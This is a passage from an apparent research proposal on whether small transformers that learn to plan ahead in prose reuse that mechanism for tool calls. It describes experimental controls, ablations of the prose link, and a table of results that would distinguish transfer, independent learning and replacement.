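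The planning prose allows a small Clever Hans cheat, because under teacher forcing the model can read "is" and write "1" without subtracting. It still has to subtract after "are", since several numbers could follow, but it may get less practice at subtraction than a model trained on control prose. The researcher should train both groups until they subtract equally well, and record any extra training this takes. Before the tool stage, the researcher should also check that changing the representation of the answer changes the earlier verb in the planning group. If it doesn't, the model hasn't learned to plan from the prose, and the comparison can't test transfer.

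If the planning group learned `count` faster but did not learn the control tool faster, practice with planning in prose would have helped. The researcher would then disable the prose link in the trained models. If tool calls no longer matched their expected results, that would mean the models had reused the mechanism. If they still matched, the practice might have helped in another way, such as by teaching the models to compute the answer earlier.

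Another group of models could start with short programs in which an early keyword has to suit a value computed later, to test whether code prepares a model better than prose does. A further group could train on prose and tool transcripts together, which would be closer to how real language models are trained. The tool stage could also use teacher forcing for some models and reinforcement learning for others, which would test Hanna and Ameisen's suggestion directly.

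Transfer in these models would show that a transformer can learn planning on prose and reuse it for tools, but not that Claude or Qwen3 did so. Failure to transfer would also be hard to generalize to larger models, because a small network may have room only for a separate, simple circuit for each task.

### Results that would separate the possible histories

The table assumes that the model plans in prose before the tool stage and learns to choose the right mode by the end.

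| History | Checkpoints | Prose link disabled during tool training | Small models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer from prose | Tool calls depend on the prose link as soon as they suit the expected result, and continue to do so | Learning slows, specifically on `count` | The planning group learns `count` faster and still needs the prose link at the end |
| Independent learning | Tool calls develop their own link and never depend on the one from prose | No specific slowdown | Both groups learn `count` equally fast, and disabling the prose link does not affect it |
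| Replacement | Tool calls depend on the prose link at first, then other components take over | Learning slows early on, but the model can reach the same final accuracy | The planning group learns `count` faster but no longer needs the prose link at the end |

In a finished model, replacement would look like independent learning, because disabling the prose link would not impair tool calls in either case. A backup circuit that took over only when the main one failed could produce the same result. To check for this, the researcher could disable the newer components in the final model while leaving the prose link intact. If tool calls still matched their expected results, but failed when both sets of components were disabled, the model would have added a second circuit while keeping a prose link that could still support tool calls.
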